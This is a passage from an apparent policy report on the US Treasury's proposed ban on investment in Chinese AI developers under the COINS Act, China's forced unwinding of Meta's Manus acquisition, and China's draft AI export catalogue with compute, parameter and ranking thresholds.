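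Treasury did not say which test made the deal notifiable. Legal 500's *Treasury's First Outbound Investment Penalty* (2026) suggests it was the test for AI intended to control robots, which seems likely given what Noematrix makes. If so, the programme's only published penalty rests on a test of use rather than compute. The use was fairly obvious in this case, although Treasury now says that uses are becoming hard to isolate.

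### What Congress asked for

Until December 2025, the programme depended on an executive order that any president could have revoked. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which Congress passed as part of the annual defence law, gave it a statutory basis. The act covers semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, supercomputing and hypersonic systems, which travel at least five times the speed of sound. It also lets Treasury add other technologies, and Treasury has proposed biotechnology.

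The act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to a list that previously included only China. Treasury says that Maduro's government no longer exists, so Venezuela falls outside the proposed definition. American sanctions already block most investment in the other four, so in practice the rules still mainly affect investment in China.

*Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026) reports that the act authorises Treasury to set technical parameters for both prohibited and notifiable technology in sectors including AI. Congress did not order a ban on all AI investment. The law firm K&L Gates, writing in National Law Review (2026), concludes that the act "does not compel this result" and expects Treasury's choice to attract a lot of comment.

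Treasury has room to change its existing approach. Under a clause quoted by Covington (2025), the new regulations shall, "as necessary, amend, terminate, supersede, revoke, or streamline" the old ones. But critics could reasonably ask whether Congress intended a prohibition with no technical parameters when it allowed Treasury to set them. Some specialists had expected a smaller change. In its note on the Amidi case, WilmerHale anticipated "only minor changes" to the outbound rules.

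### What the proposal would ban

Under the proposal, an American could not make a covered investment in any covered foreign person that develops an "SI system", the new official name for an AI system. The definition includes models that generate content or make predictions, and the applications, tools and machines that run on them. Holland & Knight lists industrial robots, driverless vehicles and "agent harnesses", the software that lets a model use other programs to carry out tasks.

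Under the proposal, a company would be a developer if it "enhances or extends the capability" of someone else's model, even if it had none of its own. Suppose a Chinese company like Larkfield trains no models and builds its hospital product on Alibaba's Qwen. Under the current rules, an American fund could probably buy a tenth of the company without telling Treasury, provided the product had none of the listed uses and the company's changes to Qwen did not make it the developer of a model above a threshold. Under the proposal, the fund could not buy any stake. The only express exception is for using an off-the-shelf system strictly for internal, non-commercial purposes. A clothing factory that fine-tunes a purchased model to plan its own shifts would not be a developer, but it might become one if it sold the fine-tuned model to other factories.

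The definition of "develop" would also cover work done through affiliates, "high-level oversight" and strategic planning. A Hong Kong holding company with no engineers could therefore count as an AI developer if its board directs a subsidiary's AI work.

Treasury would also apply broader tests for Chinese connections. A new control test would cover a company if someone from a listed country has the power to direct its management or policies, whether through votes, a contract or other means. A founder in Beijing with a small shareholding could meet this test if a contract gave them that power. A company's principal place of business would include any place where it carries out its main activities, and it could have more than one. A start-up with headquarters in California and most of its operations in Shenzhen could therefore be a covered foreign person.

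### What investors could still do

The proposal keeps the exceptions for publicly traded securities and for shares in funds registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It also keeps an exception for limited partners (passive investors in larger funds) who invest no more than $2 million or have a binding promise that the fund will not use their money for a prohibited deal. A new exception would let American banks hold shares temporarily while they underwrite a company's stock market listing.

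The proposal would also add an exception for investments of up to $50,000, but only for notifiable deals. AI would no longer have any notifiable deals, so the exception would not cover AI investments. Amidi's investment in Noematrix was above $50,000 anyway, and the new rule would prohibit it rather than just require notice.

For the first time, investors could ask Treasury whether a planned deal is prohibited. They could ask only about a real transaction whose main terms are already in a binding document, so a fund would have to do most of the work on a deal, and pay its lawyers for it, before asking. Treasury could decline to answer, and any answer it gave would not be binding.

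Treasury also plans to use information from outside the deal. National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026) reports that members of the public could submit confidential evidence about a foreign company, and that officials might publish a database of covered foreign persons. Investors would have to consider anything Treasury had told them about the target. Wilful violators would no longer face criminal penalties under the regulations, but civil fines and forced sales would remain.

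### Treasury's argument

Treasury gives two reasons for dropping the AI tiers. The first is that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". National Law Review's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI* explains that developers now improve their models with synthetic data (training material that other models generate) and new post-training methods, so training compute is a weaker guide to what a model can do. The second reason is that end uses have become "more challenging to isolate".

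Good evidence supports the first reason. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B are below the threshold for prohibition. A company whose largest model was one of these could therefore have taken private American money, as long as the investor filed a form and none of the prohibited uses applied. If the aim is to keep American capital and expertise away from China's best developers, a rule that allows investment in the maker of DeepSeek-V3 has a serious gap.

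But both models were far above the 10²³ threshold for notice. Investors in either developer would have had to notify Treasury, and officials would then have had no power under the rule to stop the investment. This was partly because Treasury set the threshold for prohibition too high. Treasury could have covered both models by setting it at 10²⁴, one of the options in the 2024 draft, though that would not have solved the problem for long, since developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation.

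### Would several tests work?

Treasury's first reason is an argument against relying on one measure. It does not show that a combination of measures would fail, and the current rule already combines compute with tests of use.

Treasury could keep its present tests and add two more, which would prohibit investment in a company if its model ranked near the top on agreed benchmarks or if its product was built on a model that itself met one of the tests. Because meeting any one test would be enough, the new rule would still prohibit everything the old one did, along with some of the models the old one missed. It would also ban investment in a larger number of harmless companies. A ban on the whole category covers every AI developer that has the necessary ties to China, including all the harmless ones.

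The choice therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Compute thresholds have become less accurate, but that does not reduce the economic cost that deterred Treasury from covering the whole AI sector in 2024. To justify the ban, Treasury would need to show that missing an advanced developer now does more harm than it did in 2024, or that investment in less advanced developers is also dangerous.

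AI developers are also looking for better measures. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in November 2026, proposed that laboratories compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. On a logarithmic scale, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company's recent models score below 0.8. Perplexity measures what the initial training achieved, so unlike a count of operations, it would reflect better data and methods as well as more chips.

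The measure has an obvious gap, though. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Post-training is one reason Treasury came to distrust compute. Kaplan thinks the measure needs more work before it could be the basis for a limit, and Pachocki's proposal would use it alongside other measurements. Neither was writing about investment, but both are responding to the lack of a single adequate measure by looking for several.

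A rule with several tests would be much harder for an investor to apply than for a laboratory. OpenAI can measure its own models on its own text, but an American fund would have to persuade a private company in Hangzhou to run a test on text that the company had not trained on, and then trust the result. The fund already has to ask about compute, and each additional test would add questions that a Chinese company may be unwilling or legally unable to answer.

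The ban looks better on this point because an investor can usually tell whether a company develops AI without seeing its training records. But the ban would also create hard cases. A lift manufacturer whose maintenance software predicts breakdowns may count as an AI developer. A company that adds a translation button to its shopping app might be "extending" the model behind it. As more companies put AI into their products, investors will spend more time working out whether a company's use of a model counts as development, and less on how powerful the model is.

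### The investor buys a company

The better argument for a broad ban is that a threshold measures a single model, but an investment supports the whole company, including the models it builds later. A fund might invest in a start-up whose only model took 10²² operations to train. The start-up could use the money to train another using a thousand times as many, with help from engineers and customers the fund had introduced. The prohibition would cover the next funding round, but the American investor would already have helped to build the kind of company the rules were meant to exclude. Any test of what a company has already built would come too late in such a case, even if it combined several measures.

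Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) that capital can speed up militarily useful capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". This is a good reason to restrict investment in young laboratories that hope to reach the frontier, but a weaker reason to restrict investment in a company that sells appointment software to dentists and has no plans to train AI models.

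Treasury could separate these two cases by banning investment by default and exempting some companies. To qualify, a company might have to show that it had trained nothing above 10²³ operations, had no listed use and had no plans for a large training run. The company would have to supply the evidence, which seems fair because it is the one seeking American investment. Although training compute is too crude a measure to identify every advanced model, it may be good enough to identify companies that are far from the frontier. The main difficulty is fraud, because Treasury cannot easily inspect a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and a founder could promise to stay small and then change course.

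The ban would also exempt public securities, so Americans could still buy listed shares in Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, while a private investment of $60,000 in the dental software company would be illegal. K&L Gates expects the new prohibitions to fall mostly on private and venture deals and on investments that come with governance rights. This makes sense if the danger lies in the managerial help and contacts that venture investors provide, since someone who buys a few listed shares offers neither. But it means the proposal would limit how Americans invest much more than it would limit their investment in advanced AI.

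### What a notice tier would keep

Treasury could also keep a notice tier for the less advanced companies. Notices take little work to handle at the current rate of about five a month, and officials can use them to see which Chinese start-ups are attracting American investors. Under a flat ban, Treasury would lose this information about private AI deals and depend more on tips, requests for feedback and its own monitoring.

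A notice alone does not stop a deal, and it usually arrives after the deal has closed. But under the current rules, an investment that would otherwise need only notice is prohibited if the target is on certain government lists. The proposal would add the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies to these. With a notice tier for AI, the government could prohibit further American investment in a worrying company by adding it to a suitable list, without banning investment in all the others. Officials could use intelligence that no investor has, and nobody would have to agree on a compute threshold.

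Lists have weaknesses of their own. Officials have to notice a company before they can list it, and its founders can leave to start another company. Investors can also provide money and advice before the company is listed. Requiring notice and a waiting period before a deal closes would address that last problem, but unless Treasury could also stop the deal during the wait, the delay would only give officials time to add the company to a list. A power to approve or reject each deal would amount to the "reverse CFIUS" that some members of Congress wanted but the COINS Act left out.

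Any of these alternatives would give investors more to work out than a flat ban. In 2025 the Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, asked Treasury for "clear, predictable, and operationally feasible rules", according to FindKnowDo's *ICI Urges Treasury to Refine Outbound Investment Rules*. A ban is more predictable than five overlapping tests, at least for companies that plainly develop AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to the 2024 draft for a different reason, warning that restrictions imposed by the United States alone could put American companies at a disadvantage against competitors without similar restrictions. That objection is stronger against a rule covering nearly every Chinese AI company than against one covering only those above a threshold.

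### Before the final rule

Treasury has left the question open and "particularly welcomes feedback" on the AI ban and on alternatives that would serve the same goal. The public has until 7 December 2026 to comment, and the COINS Act requires final regulations by 13 March 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *Treasury Proposes Significant Expansion Of U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). Ryan Majerus, a former trade official quoted by Wiseman and Tang, calls the proposal "just the first step in a fairly long process".

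Part 850 still applies in the meantime, and the new rules would not apply retroactively. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Treasury Department Releases Proposed Rule Significantly Expanding US Outbound Investment Restrictions* (2026) advises investors to check pending deals and follow-on funding against both sets of rules. An American fund that already owns part of a small Chinese AI company could probably keep its shares, but the fund could not buy more in the next private funding round if Treasury adopts the ban as written.

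## Why did China undo Meta's purchase of Manus?

Benchmark, the American venture capital firm that Treasury asked about its stake in Manus, sold that stake when Meta bought the company at the end of 2025. Four months later, China ordered Meta to undo the purchase, but it has not published its reasons. The most likely reason is that officials did not want a large American technology company to control an AI company that Chinese engineers had built in China, even though it had since moved to Singapore.

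### From Beijing to Meta

Manus is an AI agent, a program that takes a goal, breaks it into steps and uses other software to carry them out. A Chinese disputes lawyer writing for the legal directory Chambers traces the company's history. Its founder, Xiao Hong, began building software tools in Wuhan in about 2015. Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in April 2022, developed the early version of Manus. A Singapore company called Butterfly Effect was set up in about 2023, before Manus launched.

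Manus launched by invitation only in March 2025, and people resold the invitation codes, according to *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Manus relied heavily on other companies' models. Using Anthropic's Claude and other tools cost it about $2 per task on average, according to The Standard's *AI agent Manus seeks US$500 valuation*, so its sudden popularity was expensive.

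In April 2025, Benchmark led a $75 million funding round for Manus, and one of its partners joined the company's board. Press reports valued Manus at about $500 million, five times the figure at the end of 2024. Hornstein's *The Asterisk on Benchmark's Manus Exit* notes that some American venture capitalists criticised the investment as a national security risk. Treasury had opened an inquiry by 9 May, according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital's ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025), but has not announced a result. The outbound investment rule may not have covered the deal at all, because Manus ran on other firms' models.

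Manus's leaders were soon discussing a headquarters outside China. Osawa took this as a sign that they did not want the company's Chinese roots to limit its American business (*Startup Behind Manus AI Agent Navigates U.S.-China Tensions After Benchmark Deal*). In July 2025 Manus announced that it had moved from Beijing to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees across Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

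Many Chinese companies have made the same move to distance themselves from China (Fortune, 2026). The Beijing lawyer Kenneth Zhou writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that an offshore parent company gives a start-up access to global capital and looser rules on exports, data and investment, while still letting it draw on Chinese engineers.

American investors sometimes insist on the move. *The Manus Decision* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes common contract terms that require key staff to leave China and the company to close its Chinese operations. Other terms require the company to stop serving Chinese customers, for example by blocking Chinese internet addresses, or to buy back the investors' shares if a regulator intervenes. These terms make the company look less Chinese to American officials, but Chinese officials may see them as a plan to take technology out of the country.

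On 29 December 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The parties never published a price, but most press estimates were between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Meta promised there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests", according to the Associated Press' *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025), and said Manus would close its operations in China. The deal closed the same month. Manus employees moved into Meta's offices in Singapore, and Meta built the Manus agent's abilities into products including Instagram, according to eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart*.

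### The review and the order

China's commerce ministry responded on 8 January 2026 that it would work with other departments to assess the purchase under rules on export control, technology imports and exports, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border mergers. The ministry did not say that anyone had broken these rules.

In March, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing. According to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China. They could still travel within the country. The Wall Street Journal described the restriction as guidance, not a formal exit ban, and on 2 April the commerce ministry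 said it was not aware of the situation. Meta maintained that the deal had complied with the law.

On 27 April, China's security review office decided "to prohibit foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal, according to the English version published by the state news agency, Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). Morgan Lewis calls this the first publicly confirmed case in which China used its foreign investment security review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

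From the start of June, Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects, according to The Straits Times' *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data*. On 11 August, Manus told customers in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would soon be independent again. It also said it would delete some users' data created since 29 December, the date of the Meta deal, to comply with regulations in unnamed "specific jurisdictions". Those users could back up their data beforehand and restore it two days later.

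The investors that bought Manus back from Meta for $2 billion included Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG (formerly Sequoia China), which had all invested in it before the sale, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). Benchmark did not take part. Tencent took over its former stake and replaced it as the largest shareholder, though according to reports in July Tencent would hold only a minority. The founders also joined the buyback, according to an AFP report cited in Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026).

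Manus has operated independently since 1 September. In October, its parent company raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, two more investment firms with Chinese roots, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). TMTPost's *Manus收购案现重大转机，腾讯或成最大股东* reported in July that the company would keep operating from Singapore. But it is hiring researchers in Beijing again and considering a Hong Kong stock market listing, according to Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zeka Manus 500 milyon doların üzerinde yatırım topladı*.

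### China's security review law

China issued the order under its Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, which took effect on 18 January 2021. UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator* provides an English text. The NDRC houses the review office and leads its work jointly with the commerce ministry.

Foreign investors must file before investing in anything related to defence, including ordinary businesses near military sites, regardless of the size of the stake. They must also file before gaining actual control of a company in any of a long list of sectors that matter to national security, including energy, infrastructure, finance, "important information technology and Internet products and services" and "key technologies".

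A foreign investor has actual control of a company if it holds more than half of the shares, or a smaller stake whose votes can significantly affect the decisions of the board or shareholders. It also has actual control if any other arrangement gives it significant influence over the company's business decisions, staff, finances or technology. If Larkfield were Chinese and a foreign company bought a fifth of its shares along with the right to choose its head of research, the buyer might well have actual control, regardless of how capable Larkfield's models were.

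A review can have three stages.

| Stage | Time limit | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary check | 15 working days | No review needed, or a general review |
| General review | 30 working days | Clearance, or a special review |
| Special review | 60 working days, with extensions in special circumstances | Clearance, clearance with conditions, or prohibition |

The parties may not go ahead with the investment during any of these stages. Time spent gathering extra documents does not count toward the limits, and the count starts over if the parties change their plan. Fewer than 80 working days passed between the commerce ministry's statement in January and the order in April, so all three stages could have fitted within the standard limits. The government has not said when each stage began.

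If the office prohibits a deal that has already been completed, the investor must sell the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation that existed before the investment. Unlike CFIUS, the Chinese office can block a deal on its own authority. The Measures also cover greenfield investments.

Meta and Manus cannot appeal to a higher agency or a court, because China's Foreign Investment Law makes lawful security review decisions final, according to the lawyer writing for Chambers. China also published no evidence in their case, whereas Ralls, the Chinese-owned company in the American wind farm case, won the right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

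Most of the bargaining in China happens before a decision. Companies often sound out officials while they are still designing a deal, then change it or give up, according to Geopolitechs, so formal prohibitions show only part of the system's effect. Meta and Manus seem to have skipped this step. Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* reports that Shen Ziying, a Chinese lawyer who specialises in these reviews, told state-linked media that the companies should have filed and clearly had not.

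### How a Singapore company counted as Chinese

The Measures apply to foreign investment "within the territory" of China, whether direct or indirect. Formally, an American company had bought a Singaporean one, so to apply the Measures, officials had to use look-through review and treat the purchase as an indirect investment in a Chinese business.

The lawyer writing for Chambers plausibly suggests that officials could see the Beijing start-up and the Singapore company as a single business, because research on Manus began in China and much the same team kept developing much the same product after the move. The order's wording fits this theory, because it prohibits acquiring the Manus "project" rather than buying shares in a named company. But the order does not define the project, so it is unclear which companies, people, code or data officials had in mind.

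Accounts differ on whether any of the Chinese business was left when Meta bought Manus. Morgan Lewis writes that the original Chinese company had been dissolved. A lawyer quoted by China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, said that the domestic company had lost its core business but still had some minor operations. If the group still included a Chinese company, Meta had indirectly bought a business in China, and many countries' screening laws would cover an indirect purchase of this kind. If it did not, China was making the much bolder claim that it had power over a foreign company because of where its staff used to work.

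The Measures do not say how strong a company's past ties to China must be for its sale to fall under review. Morgan Lewis thinks that officials looked at where Manus had developed its technology, where its engineers had gained their expertise and how the intellectual property had left the original Chinese company. Suppose Larkfield's founders wrote their first product in Shanghai, moved to Singapore a year later, and spent the next five years there replacing every line of the code with a mostly local team. Some of the founders' expertise would still come from China, but none of the product's code would. A buyer could consult the review office before filing, but it could not tell from the published rules whether the purchase was covered.

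### Why officials used a security review

Many lawyers and policy specialists had expected China to use export controls, according to Geopolitechs. But the export catalogue then in force had no entry for AI agents, large language models or generative AI. The nearest entry covered recommendation algorithms, along with some speech and interface technology designed for Chinese or minority languages. Officials would have had to stretch it to cover a general-purpose agent aimed mainly at foreign customers.

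Export controls also offered a weaker remedy. Morgan Lewis points out that, unlike a security review, they do not include the power to unwind a completed purchase. This mattered in April 2026 because Meta had already owned Manus for four months.

Data rules were also a poor fit because they would have applied only if personal information or important data had left China, and outsiders do not know whether any did. Manus says it stores user data in the United States and Singapore.

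A security review allowed officials to consider all the risks together. Shen listed three that such a review weighs: whether a foreigner would control critical algorithms and models, whether the core research team had done its work in China and would take its skills abroad, and whether the training or user data included sensitive information from China. The advantage of a review is clearest for the second risk, because export rules can cover source code and data rules can cover customer records, but neither is well suited to engineers who emigrate and then work for Meta.

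The drawback is that companies cannot predict the result. Although a start-up can look up its technology in a catalogue or count the people whose records it sends abroad, it cannot know in advance how officials will weigh its algorithms, staff and data together.

### What the government said, and what others said for it

The order contains no reasons and names neither Meta nor any company in the Manus group. All public accounts of China's motives come from people who do not speak officially for the review office.

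The fullest explanation came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with CCTV. The account said Manus had grown with Chinese resources, repackaged itself as Singaporean and then tried to sell itself to foreigners, avoiding Chinese rules along the way. Its commentary, translated as *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, restates the order as a ban on "Meta's acquisition" of Manus. The order was not worded that way, but that is clearly what it meant. The account called actual control the red line and insisted that AI companies could still raise money and expand abroad.

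Global Times, a state-run newspaper, argued that clear security limits would reassure investors who follow the rules. A researcher at an institute under the commerce ministry told CCTV that officials had investigated, gathered evidence and consulted the people involved before deciding. These accounts are consistent and probably reflect the government's thinking. But they have no legal force, so the office does not have to follow them in its next case.

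The lawyer Kenneth Zhou suggests four concerns behind China's decision: the transfer of advanced technology, access to data linked to China, an apparent attempt to escape regulation by moving to Singapore, and competition with the United States. The public evidence is weakest for the first two, because the export catalogue did not clearly cover the technology and nobody has shown what Chinese data Manus held. The other two fit better with what officials did, since the commerce ministry first commented publicly on the case only after the American company Meta had bought Manus.

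The lawyer writing for Chambers adds an economic motive. Start-ups in China benefit from plentiful data, relatively cheap engineers and cheap electricity, and the state gets little in return if the successful ones move abroad and sell themselves to American companies. Stopping one prominent sale would warn other start-ups against doing the same.

### Was China protecting a capability or stopping a deal?

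Some evidence suggests that China was starting to guard advanced AI itself, and that Manus was the first public case. Kenneth Zhou calls the decision "more than a narrow, deal-specific ruling". Three days before the order, Bloomberg reported that China was considering requiring leading technology companies, including AI start-ups, to get government approval before accepting American investment. Securities regulators were also tightening the rules for Chinese businesses that list through offshore parent companies, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). The draft export rules, which set thresholds for very large models, followed in October.

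But neither the Measures nor the order contains any test of capability, and officials' actions correspond more closely to who owned Manus. They did not publicly object when Benchmark put an American on the board, or when the headquarters and most of the staff moved to Singapore, although both steps brought the technology closer to foreigners. They acted when Meta took control, and demanded that the purchase be cancelled. They did not require Manus to move its headquarters back to Beijing.

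Manus is also an odd choice for a government that wants to protect its most powerful models. Specialists argued throughout 2025 about whether it was a technical breakthrough or mainly a clever combination of existing models and tools. It relied so heavily on other companies' models, including an American one, that no training-compute threshold would have covered it, not even the lowest one in the American outbound rule. If China was protecting a capability, it was the engineers' skill at getting useful work out of models, which compute thresholds don't measure.

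A test of the finished product's capabilities might have covered Manus, because users found that it could do things ordinary chatbots could not. The EU's new screening law might also cover a company like Manus, since the law extends to systems built on the most powerful models.

The order's timing is thin evidence that it was a political move, though some people see it that way. The order came weeks before a planned summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing (Quartz, 2026). In *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), the law firm O'Melveny calls the timing "hardly accidental", but it is referring to the wider competition over AI. An ordinary review that began in January would also have ended at about this time, and nobody has shown that the case was part of the summit negotiations.

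The order looks like a review of one deal under a very broad standard, since foreign control prompted it and a change of owner resolved it. The company's technology and staff probably explain why officials objected to this deal and let others pass, but that does not amount to a rule about capability. If China also stopped a less provocative buyer, such as a Japanese industrial company, from buying a similar start-up in Singapore, it would be much harder to argue that the decision was mainly about Meta.

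### Why Meta obeyed

Chinese officials cannot order a court in Singapore to transfer shares, and the Measures contain no fines. Beyond the forced sale, the main penalty is a bad entry in China's national credit records for investors who fail to file, give false information or break the conditions of an approval. That is unlikely to deter a company of Meta's size, yet Manus was independent again about four months after the order.

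Morgan Lewis argues that enforcement depends on how many ties the parties still have to China, and in this case they had many. China blocks Meta's social networks, but Chinese companies use them to advertise to customers abroad, and Meta reported about $18 billion in revenue from these companies in 2024. Xiao and Ji were in China and reportedly could not leave. Tencent and the other early investors do much of their business in China, so they had good reason to help by buying the company back.

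Meta also had little support at home. Neither the White House nor Congress had commented when Geopolitechs reviewed the reaction, perhaps because some American officials had been uneasy about the deal too. The US government had questioned Benchmark's investment in Manus, which left it poorly placed to defend Meta's purchase.

China would have far less power over founders who had settled abroad with their families and sold to a company with no business in China, so the order threatens start-ups that have only just left more than those that left long ago. Xiao and Ji were already living in Singapore when officials summoned them. If they had stayed there, the NDRC would have had to rely on pressuring Meta and the investors, which might not have been enough.

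The Chinese investors recovered the company, but even with everyone's cooperation, the order could not undo whatever Meta had learned from it. Meta's engineers had five months with the Manus team and its technology before the two companies separated their systems. Meta then told its staff in an internal memo to move their existing Manus projects onto Meta's own systems.

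## How is China writing capability thresholds into its export rules?

The Manus order showed founders that China could undo a sale, but not which technology they had to keep out of foreign hands. In Announcement No. 48, issued in October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed banning the export of six AI technologies and requiring a licence for 17 more. The announcement defines many of these 23 technologies by measurable performance. The bans and licences are still a draft, but a duty to register exports of the same technologies took effect on 16 October, the day the ministries published it. That duty covers some foreign takeovers.

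### From guidance to a list

Chinese officials first tried to control investment. After the Manus case, they reportedly told several companies, including the AI developers Moonshot and StepFun and TikTok's owner ByteDance, that they needed clearance before taking American capital. Because officials gave this guidance to particular companies rather than publishing it, a start-up they had not contacted had no text to consult.

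State Council Order No. 837, a published set of regulations on outbound investment, has been in force since 1 July. It combines checks on investment, technology and data that officials previously made under separate laws. It also covers technology that leaves China through people, such as when a company sends engineers to a foreign office or trains staff there. If a Chinese Larkfield opened a subsidiary in Singapore and sent a dozen engineers to rebuild its product from memory, the order could apply even though no file crossed the border.

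荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, distinguishes this order from the October announcement. The order mainly regulates conduct, meaning where a company's people and shares go, while the announcement sets a standard for which technologies matter. Officials need both, because a company planning a foreign subsidiary cannot judge its risk until it knows whether the state considers its technology sensitive.

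China is adding the standard to an old document, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. The July 2025 version, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, added several technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. In recent years the ministries had mostly used the catalogue for industries in which China dominates world production, such as rare earths and magnets, according to ChinaTalk. The catalogue contained little about AI.

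Even so, officials had been looking closely at AI companies. Ten days before the Manus order, 刘, 蒋 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, wrote in *AI 企业出海（三）* that regulators were increasingly using look-through review for core AI technology and were interested in more than changes of ownership. But officials had no list of the technologies they were looking for.

The ministries consulted AI companies over the summer. In a statement on IT之家, the commerce ministry says research institutes and industry bodies assessed the proposals and that it listened to the main companies before publishing them. Everyone else could comment until 15 November.

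### Six bans and 17 licences

The table groups the 23 AI entries by subject, following Akin's English summary.

| Subject | Export prohibited | Licence required |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models provided as a service after training on China's "core data" | Models provided as a service after training on "important data"; core technology of models that pass a capability test |
| Agents | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Planning, teamwork, tool use and strategic decision-making above set levels |
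| Cyber tools | Generating malicious code and altering it to avoid detection | Finding software vulnerabilities, above set benchmarks |
| Fake media and hidden data | Detectors of AI-made media used to protect China's cross-border network data | Very accurate detectors; advanced methods of hiding data in images and video |
| Speech and language | None | Voice identification; translation of Chinese and minority languages |
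| Chips and clusters | None | Some chip designs; technology for running more than 10,000 AI chips together |

The ministries restrict both agents and detectors according to capability and use. An agent that passes the performance tests needs a licence, but the company cannot export it at all if it is also meant specifically or mainly for power grids, the armed forces or core government work. A general detector needs a licence once it reaches 98% accuracy and 98% recall (the share of fakes it catches). If a detector mainly protects China's network data, the company cannot export it once it reaches 95%. The rule is stricter for these detectors, presumably because a forger who obtained one could practise until the fakes got past it.

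Cyber tools are harder to sort by use, since the same program can find flaws for a system's owner or for an attacker. Jincheng Tongda & Neal notes that the draft accounts for this by requiring a licence for vulnerability-discovery tools and banning only tools for malicious code. The ban applies only if those tools meet specified thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. These entries best fit the commerce ministry's stated aim of keeping dangerous technology away from terrorists and other non-state actors, while it is less clear how a licence for minority-language translation would serve that aim.

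China's regulations on technology trade require exporters of restricted technology to obtain a licence in two stages. The exporter first applies for a letter of intent, and officials have 30 working days to decide. The exporter may hold substantive negotiations with the foreign party and sign a contract only after receiving the letter. It then submits the contract and waits up to 15 working days for the licence. This order would be awkward for a company raising money, because investors usually expect to agree on terms before anyone asks a ministry for permission.

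### Three tests, any one of which is enough

The draft's most important entry covers the core technology of large models. Its three tests are training compute (10²⁶ operations), size (two trillion parameters) and a "global leading" level of ability, defined as ranking in the world's top ten.

The draft's three tests for the core technology of large models are alternatives, so meeting any one of them is enough. 荣 describes the draft's terms this way, as do ChinaTalk, which also worked through the annex, and two law firms, Jincheng Tongda & Neal and Greenberg Traurig (2026), in *China's Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls*. The Straits Times instead described the rule as covering models that either were trained on important data and had two trillion parameters, or ranked in the top ten. Under that reading, a Chinese company could freely export a giant model if it had trained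 the model on harmless public text and kept it out of the rankings. But the restriction on models trained on important data is a separate entry in the draft.

The three tests currently catch very different numbers of Chinese models, so it matters which one a model meets. No Chinese model meets the compute test. According to ChinaTalk, Epoch AI's estimates as of 20 October put the Chinese models with the most training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four models meet the parameter test: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

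The name of the last model helps to explain the difference. In the usual naming style, it has 2.4 trillion parameters in total, of which 95 billion are active for any one token. Since training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, Alibaba would have needed this many tokens to reach the compute threshold:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 95 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.75 × 10¹⁴

That is 175 trillion tokens, about twelve times what DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, about seven trillion tokens would be enough. Chinese laboratories tend to build sparse (mixture-of-experts) models like this one because they have fewer chips than their American rivals, and a rule based on compute alone, like California's, would miss such models.

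The rank test covers models that fall below both numerical thresholds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the parameter threshold, but 荣 places it in the global top ten. Without the rank test, a laboratory could keep its models off the list, however good they were, by designing them with 1.9 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk points out that the number of parameters is a design choice and that laboratories might do this.

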